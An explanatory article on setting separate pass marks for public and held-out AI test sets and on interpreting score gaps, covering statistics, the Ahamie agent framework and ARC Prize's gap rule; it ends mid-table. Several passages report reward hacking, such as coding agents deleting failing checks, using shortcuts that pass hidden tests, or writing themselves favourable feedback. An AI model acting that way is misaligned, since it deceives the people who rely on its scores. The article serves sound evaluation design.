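# Separate pass marks for public and held-out test sets, and what a gap between the two scores means

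## Two test sets, two pass marks and the gap between them

People who test AI systems usually run the system on a fixed collection of cases and count how many it gets right. The cases may be questions with known answers, programming tasks with automatic checks, or prompts that a safe system should refuse. Many testers divide the collection in two. The public set (also called the visible or observable suite) contains cases the developer, or the system itself, can see. The held-out set (also called hidden or private) contains cases the tester keeps from both and uses only for scoring. The tester then has to choose a pass mark, the minimum score required, for each set and decide what to conclude when the two scores differ.

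The public set gives developers feedback. They can see which cases the system failed and how, then change something and try again. After enough rounds, the score on those cases goes up, but the changes may help only with those cases. The held-out set shows whether the improvement carries over to cases that nobody was adjusting for.

Testers also need held-out cases, because their own adjustments can inflate a score. Independent evaluators often try many prompts and settings to get the best from a model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide written for them by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises them to tune on 70–80% of the cases and report the score from a separate 20–30%, which they should not look at beforehand. The Network counts tuning and reporting on the same cases among the most common and serious mistakes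 evaluators make. The percentages are a rule of thumb, since the number of cases usually matters more than the share.

The two sets also serve different people. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, compare arrangements by who trusts the result. When developers hold all the data and the answers, they are confident in their scores, but the user has little reason to be. When developers see neither, the user can trust the score, but the developers have little idea how their method will fare. The usual competition format, in which developers get the cases without the answers, falls between these two.

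FrontierMath, a benchmark (a reusable standard test) of difficult mathematics questions built by the research organisation Epoch AI, has a split like this. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 questions from Epoch AI and has the statements and solutions of all but 50.

### Two kinds of held-out set

Some held-out sets, such as the 50 FrontierMath questions, contain new tasks of the same kind as the public ones. A system's score on such a set indicates whether its skill extends beyond the tasks it has practised on.

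Other held-out sets contain new tests of the same piece of work. A coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software by itself) produces a program while it can see some of the tests, and the tester then runs further tests on it. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, suggests hidden tests that check different values from the visible ones, because these may expose a program that has the expected answers written into it. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, changes more than the values. In its database task, the visible tests try three query commands one at a time, and the hidden tests can combine all three in a single query.

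The meaning of a poor held-out score therefore depends on the design. A poor score on new tasks is evidence against the system's general ability, while a poor score on new tests of one program is evidence against that program, since the same system might have written a sound one on another attempt.

### What the tester discloses

Holding back test cases is one of several choices about secrecy. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues divide a benchmark into its content and its design. The content is the questions, the answer key and the scoring rules. The design is the account of what the test is supposed to measure, with the evidence that it does so.

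They place five existing tests on this map. Stanford's HELM publishes nearly everything, so anyone can check it or train on it. SEAL, a set of leaderboards run by the data company Scale AI, keeps its questions private and discloses only broad task categories. Chatbot Arena constantly collects new prompts from its users, who vote between two anonymous models, but its ranking formula is public and fixed, so developers can tune their models to it. The face recognition tests of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) follow published protocols but use images that no vendor sees. The SAT, the American college admission test, combines secret questions with extensive published studies of what the scores predict.

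Truong and colleagues favour that last combination, private content with public design, but add that secrecy is harder to maintain for AI than for school pupils. To test a company's model, the tester usually has to send it the questions, and the company may log them. A held-out set exposed this way is semi-private, because some leakage is possible. NIST is still extending the sequestered approach. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a new programme that will score vision-language models on datasets closed to their developers.

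### Pass marks and gap tolerance

The gap is the public score minus the held-out score, in percentage points. A gap tolerance is the largest gap that a tester accepts before rejecting or investigating a result. A system can meet the pass marks and exceed the gap tolerance, or the reverse, though the two kinds of limit are easy to confuse. Suppose a tester requires 80% on both sets and tolerates a gap of 5 points. A system that scores 97% on the public set and 83% on the held-out set meets both pass marks, but its gap of 14 points exceeds the tolerance. Another system that scores 78% on both sets is within the tolerance because its gap is zero, but it fails both pass marks.

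A higher pass mark on the held-out set doesn't limit the gap either. One software framework requires 80% on its visible cases and 85% on its hidden ones. A system that scores 99% on the visible cases and 86% on the hidden ones passes with a gap of 13 points, while a system that scores 84% on both fails. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, has instead published limits on the gap itself.

The tester must also decide whether to announce the marks. Truong and colleagues distinguish a mark that is fixed but secret from one that the tester has not yet fixed. The two create different incentives because developers can try to guess a fixed mark. Most of the economic models reviewed in the paper favour some secrecy, since a developer who knows the exact rule can work to it, though in one model secrecy can backfire. The paper is slightly inconsistent about pass marks, listing scoring thresholds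 with the content to hide but scoring criteria with the design to publish. The argument for hiding marks looks much weaker than the argument for hiding test cases, because publishing a mark reveals none of the cases, and outsiders who don't know the mark can't tell whether the tester moved it.

### What makes up a gap

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt two image-recognition tests with new pictures and wrote the difference between old and new results as a sum of three terms. One term stood for adaptation to the old test, one for systematic differences between the old and new pictures, and one for chance. They ran the models on both sets themselves. Testers often cannot, or do not, keep conditions so uniform, and the sum then needs a fourth term:

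gap = difficulty mismatch + gain from exposure + run differences + chance

Difficulty mismatch means that one set is harder than the other, so even a system that was not fitted to the public set scores differently on the two. If a tester assigns cases to the sets at random from one pool, any difference in difficulty is due to chance. Sets written by different people, or by the same people a year apart, may differ systematically in difficulty.

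The gain from exposure is the part of the public score that comes from the system having seen the public cases, or from someone having tuned it on them. Most testers who examine a gap are looking for this gain.

Differences in how the two sets are run can contribute to the gap between their scores. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding tasks, with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. It learned this from the other evaluators' transcripts because the benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify a configuration. The International Network lists less obvious differences, such as how much reasoning a tester allows the model, or whether a hosting company serves the model in compressed form. If a developer reports the public score from its own set-up and an outside tester measures the held-out score on another, some of the gap may come from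 the difference in set-up.

A gap of eight points could come entirely from exposure, entirely from a difference in difficulty, or from both, and the figure alone cannot show which. The two effects can also cancel. If the held-out cases are 6 points easier and exposure adds 6 points to the public score, the gap is zero and the tester sees nothing wrong. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell adaptation from a difference between the sets with a single model, so they compared many.

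Three mechanisms can make a public score too flattering, and each leaves different traces.

Contamination means that test questions or answers, or close copies of them, were in the system's training data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) lists three routes. Developers may scrape a published test from the web; the test may draw on material already public, such as Wikipedia; or a company may store the questions that evaluators send to its model and train a later model on them. The third route can also contaminate a held-out set. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately contaminated language models by training them on web text mixed with varying numbers of copies of MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and found that performance improved with contamination. Truong and colleagues cite a 2023 case in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from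 the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones.

Adaptive overfitting occurs when a score rises because somebody used earlier scores on the same test to make choices. It can happen without any training on the questions. A developer who tries twenty settings and keeps the one with the best score has partly selected for luck on those cases, and the luck will not recur on others. This can also gradually make a held-out set less useful if the tester keeps reporting scores on it. Cioppa and colleagues point out that developers can use the returned scores to infer what the hidden set contains.

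In reward hacking, a system raises its measured score without doing what the tester wanted to measure. For example, a coding agent may delete a failing check or find a solution file left in the test environment. *SpecBench* measures this behaviour by the gap between visible and hidden pass rates. *Countdown-Code* (2026), another study of reward hacking, cautions that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not evidence of it on its own. An ordinary bug can produce the same pattern. A zero gap does not rule out reward hacking either, because in three cases in *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, the coding agent Claude Code used a shortcut that passed both the visible and the held-out tests without solving the problem in general.

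### How large a gap chance can produce

Of the four terms, chance is the one that a tester can estimate from the two scores and the numbers of cases. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger stock of possible questions. Another draw would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation. For a score p on n right-or-wrong cases it is √(p(1 − p)/n). When two scores come from separate sets of cases, their squared standard errors add:

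standard error of the gap = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here p₁ and n₁ are the score and number of cases for the public set, and p₂ and n₂ are those for the held-out set. Multiplying the result by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin.

If a system scores 84% on 100 public cases and 76% on 100 held-out cases, the two terms under the root are 0.84 × 0.16/100 = 0.00134 and 0.76 × 0.24/100 = 0.00182. The root of their sum is 0.056, and the margin is about 11 points. The 8-point gap could therefore be chance. A system with no real difference between the sets would show a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in six. With 1,000 cases in each set, the same scores give a margin of about 3.5 points, and chance no longer plausibly explains the whole gap. The other three terms are still unknown.

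The margin of error on the gap depends mostly on the size of the smaller set. With 1,000 public cases and only 100 held-out ones, the margin is still almost 9 points. For a model that scored about half on both parts of the FrontierMath questions, 250 visible and 50 held out, it would be about 15 points.

A gap tolerance has to account for these figures. If a system's true ability is 80% on both sets and each set has 100 cases, a tolerance of 5 points will reject it by chance nearly one time in five. With 1,000 cases in each set, that falls to about 3 times in 1,000. NIST lists failure to quantify uncertainty accurately among the common faults in benchmark reporting, and a tolerance chosen without considering the number of cases has the same fault.

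The formula rests on an approximation that needs a fair number of cases, and statisticians differ on how many. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) accepts it above 100. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) is stricter. In its simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals for a single score contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The approximation also fails when scores are close to 0% or 100%. For the Codeforces result, ten out of ten against none out of ten, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which can't be right for only twenty problems. For single scores on small sets, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, neither of which shrinks to zero width when every answer is right or every answer is wrong.

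The formula also assumes that cases are independent, but questions that come in groups, such as several about one passage of text, are not. Miller found that accounting for the grouping roughly tripled the standard error on one reading test. Twenty hidden tests of one program also form such a group, since a single mistake can fail them all.

When hidden and visible tests check the same work, one program produces both scores, so they tend to rise and fall together. Miller's formula for paired results, which he gives for two models answering the same questions, subtracts this shared variation. If 100 programs each face one visible and one hidden test, with the same scores of 84% and 76% and a correlation of 0.5 between the two outcomes, the margin of error shrinks from 11 points to just under 8, so the 8-point gap falls barely outside it.

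## A hidden pass mark of 0.85 above a visible one of 0.80

Ahamie is a small open-source framework for AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks with software tools. It works with Mastra, another agent framework. Ahamie's *The closed loop* compares the arrangement to an industrial control system. Mastra runs the agent and its tools, while Ahamie supplies the tests, a record of what the agent achieved and an outer loop that revises the agent's instructions when a test fails. Few people use it yet. Socket's *@ahamie/eval*, an entry in a security company's software package index, lists one maintainer and ten downloads a week for the testing module.

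Ordinary software usually has to pass all its tests. But an agent can handle a request well on one run and badly on the next, so its developer has to decide what share of passes is enough. The software company StrongDM now measures a degree of "satisfaction" instead of requiring every test to pass, because much of its software contains agents. It also keeps many of its test scenarios outside the codebase, like a holdout set, because an agent can rewrite a test stored beside the code to match what the code does.

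The example in Ahamie's *Define a hidden-golden eval partition* tests an agent that writes summaries. The developer lists some cases in the test file, where the agent can read them, and sets a pass mark of 0.80 for the suite. The hidden cases, which Ahamie calls "hidden-golden", are in a separate storage folder and have a pass mark of 0.85. The package's readme gives the same pass marks.

The visible and hidden test cases are in separate folders, each read through its own account. The agent has the account for the visible cases. Only the program that runs the tests has the account for the hidden ones, and the developer must not give the agent any tool that uses it. A diagnostic command warns if the two accounts overlap.

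Ahamie's *Sensor isolation* explains why. An agent with access to its own measurements can fake a success, for instance by writing itself five-star feedback or by editing its assigned task and then marking it closed. The maintainer calls the result "eval rot", in which reported quality rises while customer ratings and retention fall. Ahamie therefore also rejects any outcome record from a system the agent can write to. The maintainer thinks instructions to the agent would not be enough, because the problem is what the agent can reach.

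These barriers keep the hidden cases from the agent but not from its developers. A developer who adds a user's complaint to the hidden cases has read it, and may then adjust the agent's prompt until the agent handles that complaint. The case then loses much of its value as a held-out case, even though it is still hidden from the agent. To prevent this, a team would have to give the hidden cases to someone who does not tune the agent.

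Under the guide, developers also put different kinds of cases in each set. The visible set contains cases the agent could usefully learn from and synthetic edge cases, which are unusual situations invented by a developer. The hidden set contains user reports from production and cases that reveal a known failure without hinting at it. Because the sets differ by design, they probably differ in difficulty too, so 0.85 on the hidden set may be more or less demanding than 0.80 on the visible one.

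### Possible reasons for the higher mark

The maintainer does not explain the higher hidden pass mark in the guide, the readme or the page on sensor isolation. It may be a deliberate choice or only an example value. Several arguments could justify it, some better than others.

It makes sense for the hidden score to decide whether a system passes, but that is a poor reason to set the hidden mark higher, even if it is the simplest one. If a tester needs a system that succeeds 80% of the time, and the hidden cases represent the work fairly, the natural hidden mark is 0.80, apart from an allowance for chance. If tuning adds 6 points to the visible score, a system with a real success rate of 80% will score about 86% on the visible cases, so a tester who wanted the two marks to be equally strict would set the visible one higher.

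A better argument is that failures on hidden cases do more harm. Ahamie's hidden cases include problems that real users have reported, whereas a visible edge case may never occur outside the test. A mark of 0.80 allows 20 failures in 100 and a mark of 0.85 allows 15, so a tester who accepts the same total harm on both sets is treating a hidden failure as one-third more harmful than a visible one. That is plausible for a summary that leaves out a minor point. For an agent that can delete a customer's records, one-third is far too little, and no pass mark based on an average score is adequate, because the tester would want certain cases to pass every time.

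This argument depends on where the cases came from, not on their being hidden. A team that put its production reports in the visible set would have the same reason for a high mark there. Using production reports also makes the hidden score harder to use as a forecast of how often users will get bad results. Suppose an agent handles 97% of requests correctly and the hidden set consists of reports about the other 3%. A score of 0.85 would then mean that a new version has fixed most of the known failures, not that 15% of users can expect a bad summary.

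The visible cases might also be harder, since someone invented them to be awkward, and then the lower visible mark only corrects for difficulty. But hidden cases collected from complaints may be harder still, because people seldom report a summary that was fine. The tester can check by running a few systems that nobody has tuned on either set. If they average 78% on the visible cases and 83% on the hidden ones, marks of 0.80 and 0.85 are about equally strict. If they average 83% on the visible cases and 78% on the hidden ones, the hidden mark is in effect 10 points stricter, which is probably more than anyone intended.

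### A guard band against lucky scores

The remaining argument is that a system with a true success rate of 0.80 will, by chance, score above 0.80 on about half of the hidden sets a tester might draw. A tester who wants to be reasonably sure that the true rate is at least 0.80 therefore has to set the pass mark higher. Engineers call this margin a guard band.

Suppose that a score is simply the share of cases passed and that the cases are independent. The tester wants a system at 0.80 or below to have no more than a 5% chance of reaching the mark, which is what 95% one-sided confidence means. In the usual approximation the mark must then exceed 0.80 by 1.645 standard errors:

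0.85 − 0.80 = 1.645 × √(0.80 × 0.20/n)

Solving for n gives (1.645 × 0.4/0.05)², or about 173 cases. With that many, five points is the right guard band. Ahamie's example points to a folder of hidden cases without fixing how many it should hold, and the same five points can be far too little or more than enough. Exact binomial calculations, which need no approximation, give these figures:

| Hidden cases | Passes needed for 0.85 | Chance that a system with a true rate of 0.80 passes | Passes needed to keep that chance at 5% or less |
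|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 41% | 20 |
| 50 | 43 | 19% | 45 |
| 100 | 85 | 13% | 87 |
| 200 | 170 | 4% | 170 |
| 1,000 | 850 | under 0.01% | 822 |

With 20 cases, only a perfect score would give the tester 95% confidence that the true pass rate is above 0.80. With 1,000 cases, 822 passes are enough, so a mark of 0.85 is a higher requirement instead of a precaution. A system with a true rate of 0.82 exceeds the required 0.80 but would reach 850 passes less than 1% of the time. A tester who wants a guard band should fix the required rate and the confidence first, then calculate the mark from the number of cases.

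Production reports are unlikely to be independent, because several users often report the same fault. If the cases come in groups of m and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the tester needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many cases. For groups of four with a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.5, and the 173 cases become about 433. Partial credit can lower the required number below the table's figure but cannot raise it, because scores between 0 and 1 vary no more than pass-or-fail results with the same average.

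### What the stricter mark costs

A higher pass mark rejects more bad systems and also more good ones. Suppose a team has 100 hidden cases and needs a system with a true rate of at least 0.80. One candidate is overfitted and does very well on the visible cases, but its true rate on hidden cases is 0.75. Another is sound, with a true rate of 0.87.

Raising the hidden pass mark from 0.80 to 0.85 cuts the overfitted system's chance of passing from 14.9% to 1.1%. It also cuts the sound system's chance from 98.3% to 77.6%, so more than one in five sound systems would fail.

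The value of the higher mark depends on how many candidates of each kind the team sees and how harmful each mistake is. The higher mark prevents about 14 wrongful passes per 100 overfitted systems but adds about 21 wrongful rejections per 100 sound ones. If the two kinds are equally common, it is worthwhile only when a wrongful pass is more than 1.5 times as harmful as a wrongful rejection. If one candidate in five is overfitted, a wrongful pass has to be about six times as harmful.

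A hidden pass mark of 0.85 makes sense for many products, even though it wrongly rejects more versions, because a wrongful rejection delays the team by some days while a wrongful release may harm users. The case for 0.85 is weak for a research team choosing which of several ideas to develop further, because a wrongful pass leads to another round of experiments while a wrongful rejection may end work on a good idea.

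Adding hidden cases reduces both mistakes at once. With 400 cases and a mark of 0.80, the overfitted system passes about 1% of the time, as it did with 100 cases and a mark of 0.85, and the sound system almost always passes. Raising the mark gives the same protection but rejects more good versions, so if the team can reasonably collect 300 more cases, it should probably do that first.

### Small sets and repeated tries

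A small team may have 20 hidden cases, so a system needs at least 17 passes to reach the 0.85 mark. A system with a true rate of 0.80 reaches it 41% of the time, one at 0.85 reaches it 65% of the time, and one at 0.90 reaches it 87% of the time. Even the overfitted system, with a true rate of 0.75, passes 23% of the time. Better systems are more likely to pass, but one run is weak evidence of a system's true rate.

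Retries make this much worse. If the system with a true rate of 0.80 gets five tries, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.41)⁵, or about 93%. The overfitted system's chance rises to about 72%, so the mark is no longer strict. Even if the team required 19 passes out of 20, the first system would still have a 30% chance of passing within five tries.

These figures assume that the tries are independent and that the system's true rate stays the same. The tries would be independent if the tester drew 20 new hidden cases each time. If the tester reuses the same 20 cases and the system always gives the same answers, the second try has the same result as the first, so the chance of passing stays at 41%. Most agents fall between these extremes because their answers vary from run to run, but the same cases remain equally difficult.

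Ahamie's *Run the software factory* has its own retry loop, in which the developer sets a pass mark of 0.85 and allows up to five rounds. When a version falls short, the loop takes a visible case that the version failed, adds the reason for the failure to the agent's specification and tries again. The sample run scores 0.62, then 0.78, then 0.91, and stops.

The tries in such a loop are not independent, so 93% would be the wrong forecast for it. Each revision may make the agent better, in which case a later pass is deserved, or it may just patch one visible case. Either could explain the rise from 0.62 to 0.91, and a tester would need fresh hidden cases to find out which did. The loop does have one good safeguard, since the text it adds to the specification comes only from visible failures and reveals nothing about the content of the hidden ones.

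Developers can also tune on hidden scores if they see them repeatedly. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) explains that competition organisers often keep one private set for the running ranking and another for the final result for this reason. A team with a retry loop could do the same by using one hidden set during development and the other only once, at the end. The second set would also give an uninflated score for a version the team had picked as the best of many.

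If a team cannot avoid retries, it can count them and raise the pass mark. With five tries, it can divide the 5% allowance by five, so that a system at 0.80 has at most a 1% chance of passing on each try. On 100 hidden cases, this raises the requirement from 87 passes to 90. The adjustment works even when the tries are correlated, because the chance of passing at least once cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. It fails if the developers learn something about the hidden cases from earlier tries, because a system at 0.80 may then have more than a 1% chance of passing on later ones.

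### When the hidden mark should be equal or lower

Equal marks suit a set that the tester has split at random, because one number can then serve as the requirement for both halves. The visible score will usually overstate the system's performance, but this is no reason to change the hidden mark, because the tester can let the hidden result decide. Equal marks also make it clear that a system which passes the visible set and fails the hidden one has faced different cases, not a higher standard.

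If the hidden cases are harder, a lower mark can be just as strict. For example, if untuned systems score 6 points lower on the hidden cases than on the visible ones, a hidden mark of 0.74 requires the same ability as a visible mark of 0.80. The tester needs to measure that difference with systems that have seen neither set. If the tester estimates it from the candidate's own scores, the correction will cancel out the overfitting that the hidden set is meant to detect.

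Errors in scoring can also make a high mark stricter than it looks. Ahamie's built-in measures include mechanical ones, such as an exact match with the expected answer or a limit on cost, and a custom judge that the developer supplies. A synthetic case can have an exact answer because someone designed it that way. A user's complaint about a poor summary will more often need a judge, and judges make mistakes. If a judge marks 5% of good answers as bad and 5% of bad answers as good, a system with a true rate p will show on average:

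0.95p + 0.05(1 − p)

A system with a true success rate of 85% scores 81.5%, and it would need a true rate of almost 89% to score 85%. A tester who wants a true rate of 0.85 and has measured the judge's errors should therefore set the mark at about 0.815, before adding any guard band. Lowering the mark without measuring those errors is a guess that favours the developer.

Expected shrinkage, the usual fall in score from visible to hidden cases after honest tuning, is a more doubtful reason. If similar systems usually lose 4 points, a tester might accept 0.76 on the hidden set from a system that scored 0.80 on the visible one. This is reasonable for checking whether the system has lost more than normal, but it is wrong if users need a success rate of 80%, because they will experience the hidden rate, however normal the drop is.

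### A looser limit on the road

European car emissions law has used a looser pass mark for the less predictable of two tests. Carmakers knew the laboratory procedure in detail, and some exploited it. In the best-known case, which Gal presents as a parallel for AI evaluation, Volkswagen's cars switched to a cleaner mode under test conditions and returned to normal on the road. The EU added a road test, and the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) defined its limit as the laboratory limit times a conformity factor. For nitrogen oxides from diesel cars, the laboratory limit was 80 milligrams per kilometre. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), a brief from the Commission's scientific service, the factor was first 2.1, then 1.43, and 1.1 from September 2023. Those factors give road limits of 168, about 114 and 88 milligrams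 per kilometre. The road test resembles a hidden test set only in that the manufacturer cannot prepare for one exact course, since the test itself isn't secret.

The factor combined two allowances. The regulation justifies 2.1 as a way to let manufacturers adapt gradually, and the later, smaller margin as an allowance for error in portable measuring equipment. Only the second is a guard band. It protected carmakers from failing because of measurement error, whereas Ahamie's extra five points protect users from a system that passes by luck. As the equipment improved, less allowance was needed, and the EU reduced the margin.

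The cities of Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors. In December 2018 the General Court of the European Union, in *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris* (2018), annulled the road limits because the Commission had no power to change the Euro 6 standard, which contains the laboratory limit. The judges added that the road and laboratory limits were so far apart that it was impossible to know whether a car met that standard. According to DieselNet's *EU*, an online guide to the rules, the European Parliament then wanted to abolish the factors by the end of September 2022, while the member states' governments considered the equipment still too inaccurate. In January 2022 the Court of Justice, in *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (2022), overturned the ruling because the regulation did not directly concern the cities,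 so they had no right to sue. It did not decide whether the factors were justified.

The General Court's remark about knowledge applies to any loose hidden mark. A car that emitted 160 milligrams on the road passed under the first factor, and the pass alone did not show whether it would have met a limit of 80. Yet the loose test seems to have done some good. The Joint Research Centre tested 117 cars on the road. Most of the diesels from before the new test exceeded the laboratory limits, some emitting several grams per kilometre. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the new test met its limits. A better laboratory test and stricter market checks arrived at about the same time, so the improvement cannot all be credited to the road test. Still, a lenient limit on realistic driving probably achieved more than a strict one on a procedure that carmakers could prepare for.

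### The visible mark

The visible mark affects how long developers tune to the visible cases before anyone opens the hidden set. A mark of 0.95 gives them a reason to keep tuning long after they could have stopped with a mark of 0.80.

A high visible mark can also favor an overfitted system over a sound one. Suppose the overfitted system has a true rate of 0.92 on the visible set and 0.75 on the hidden set, the sound system has a true rate of 0.87 on both, and each set has 100 cases. Raising the visible mark from 0.80 to 0.90 lowers the overfitted system's chance of meeting it from nearly 100% to 82%, but lowers the sound system's chance from 98% to 23%.

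With the hidden mark at 0.85, raising the visible mark from 0.80 to 0.90 adds almost no protection against overfitted systems and rejects most sound ones. The overfitted system's chance of passing both tests falls from 1.1% to 0.9%, while the sound system's chance falls from 76% to 18%.

A low visible mark works as a first screen. It catches broken versions before the team uses a hidden run on them, which also limits how often anyone learns a hidden score. If the scores in Ahamie's sample loop, 0.62, 0.78 and 0.91, were visible scores, a screen at 0.80 would have sent only the third version on to the hidden cases.

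The visible pass mark should depend on how hard the visible cases are. A mark of 0.80 is low enough for the sound system above, which would fail it by bad luck less than 2% of the time. If the visible cases were hard enough to lower the system's true pass rate on them to 0.80, the same mark would reject it 44% of the time, before it was tested on the hidden cases. The team would have to lower the mark to 0.72 to let it through 98% of the time again. At the other extreme, coding agents can become so good at satisfying visible tests that they all pass, and the visible mark no longer screens any out.

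## ARC Prize's limits on the gap between public and semi-private scores

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a series of reasoning tests called ARC-AGI, limits the gap between public and semi-private scores, which separate pass marks don't do. When an outside researcher submits a system, the foundation accepts the score only if the two results are close enough.

ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and AGI for artificial general intelligence. François Chollet, who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, published the first version in 2019. Each task in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test taker has to work out the rule and gets two attempts at applying it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule and none needs specialist knowledge,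 because Chollet wanted a test that nobody could prepare for. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules.

Anyone can download the public tasks. The foundation uses the semi-private ones to test commercial models. Only a few trusted parties have access to the private tasks, which the foundation uses to decide its prize competitions.

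| Version | Public | Semi-private | Private | Gap tolerance | Easier set, according to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 tasks | 100 tasks | 100 tasks | 10 points | Public |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 120 tasks | 120 tasks | 120 tasks | 3 points | About equal |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 games | 55 games | 55 games | 15 points | Semi-private |

*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) gives the set sizes for ARC-AGI-1, which also has 400 easier training tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes of the two hidden sets in ARC-AGI-2. *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize, 2026), a results page for one model, lists the public tasks of all three versions. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* puts the semi-private set at 55 games, and The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives a total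 of 135. Subtracting the public and semi-private games from that total leaves 55 for the private set.

### What the rule requires

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* requires the public and semi-private scores to be "in good agreement". They agree if they are within 10 points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3.

The policy gives a reason for each figure. On ARC-AGI-1 the public tasks are easier, so the foundation expects the public score to be higher. On ARC-AGI-2 the two sets are much closer in difficulty, so the tolerance is small. On ARC-AGI-3 the public games are harder, so the foundation expects the semi-private score to be higher. These reasons explain why the tolerance is wider for some versions than for others, but not why a particular tolerance is 10 points instead of 6 or 14.

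The rule covers open-source systems that outsiders submit. The policy sets no limit on the gap for commercial models that the foundation chooses to test. It does require the company's commercial service to earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with many paying customers needs a model that works on more than one benchmark. That seems a weak safeguard, because a high benchmark score also helps to sell a model. Chollet and colleagues mention the common complaint that companies train for tests to get marketing figures.

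Two ARC-AGI scores can also differ for reasons unrelated to the test set. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that one model scored 62.7% and then 99.9% on the same semi-private games. The second score was higher because that run used a different harness (the software between the model and the game), which preserved the model's earlier reasoning between requests.

### The 2024 scores behind the rule

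The foundation's 2024 prize competition allowed no internet access, which excluded the leading commercial models, so it opened a second leaderboard for them and created the semi-private set to check the results. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gave the first five pairs of scores. The standard errors in the last column come from the formula for two separate sets of cases.

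| System | Public | Semi-private | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt's method | 42% | 43% | −1 | 5.5 |
| icecuber | 39% | 17% | 22 | 4.5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 21% | 14% | 7 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 4 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Four of the five systems did worse on the semi-private tasks. ARC Prize said it did not know exactly why and offered four possible explanations. The sets were fairly small, so chance could play a part. Models might have trained on the public tasks, whose solutions are public on GitHub. Developers might have fitted their methods to the public examples. The public tasks might also be easier, since they came first and nobody had calibrated the sets against each other.

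Chance could explain any of these gaps except icecuber's, which is almost five standard errors. The three language models' gaps are all less than two standard errors. These three gaps are in the same direction, but they are not independent evidence because the models answered the same tasks. A semi-private set that happened to contain a few more hard tasks would have lowered all three scores.

Icecuber won the 2020 competition with a brute-force search for a program that solves each puzzle. It contains no language model, so contaminated training data cannot explain its gap. Icecuber predates the semi-private set, yet its 17% there is close to the 20% it scored on the private set in 2020. The public score is therefore the outlier. The author may have fitted Icecuber to the public tasks, or those tasks may be easier, and these scores are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

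Greenblatt's result suggests that the public and semi-private sets may differ little in difficulty. His method, which used GPT-4o to write thousands of short programs for each task and keep the most promising, scored about the same on both. But the margin of error on the gap between its two scores is about 11 points, so the public set could still be 8 or 9 points easier for this method.

By January 2025, the foundation had a rule under which Chollet and colleagues considered a result overfit if its public and semi-private scores differed by more than 10 points. One of the seven results in their table exceeded that limit. Ekin Akyürek's team, which adjusted a language model on each puzzle's examples before solving that puzzle, scored 62.8% on the public tasks and 47.5% on the semi-private ones, a gap of 15.3 points. The foundation kept the result on the leaderboard and gave the team's paper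 second prize.

Calling that result overfit would have been too confident. The other six systems in the table scored on average 3.6 points higher on the public set than on the semi-private set, so Akyürek's gap was about 12 points above that average, or 2.1 standard errors. A given system would land that far from the average by chance about one time in thirty, so one such result among seven is not very surprising. The current policy no longer uses the word "overfit" for a gap outside the tolerance.

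The rule had a clearer purpose in 2024 than it has now. The public score was then the headline figure on the second leaderboard, and ARC Prize used the semi-private score to verify it, so a large gap meant the headline figure was probably too high. Now ARC Prize recognises only scores on its hidden tasks. If a researcher overfits a system to the public tasks, its semi-private score will be low, so a reader who sees only that score is not misled. A large gap is therefore a much weaker reason to reject a score than it was, but it is still worth investigating, for example because the submitted code may have failed to run properly on the new tasks.

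### How often chance breaks the tolerance

Consider a system with the same true score on both sets, which the rule ought to accept. If that score is 50% on ARC-AGI-2, the standard error of the gap is:

√(0.5 × 0.5/120 + 0.5 × 0.5/120) = 0.065

That is about 6.5 points, more than twice the 3-point tolerance. If the tasks were independent random draws, about 64% of such systems would miss the tolerance by chance. The same calculation for all three versions gives:

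| Version | Tolerance | Standard error at a true score of 50% | Outside the tolerance at 50% | Outside the tolerance at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
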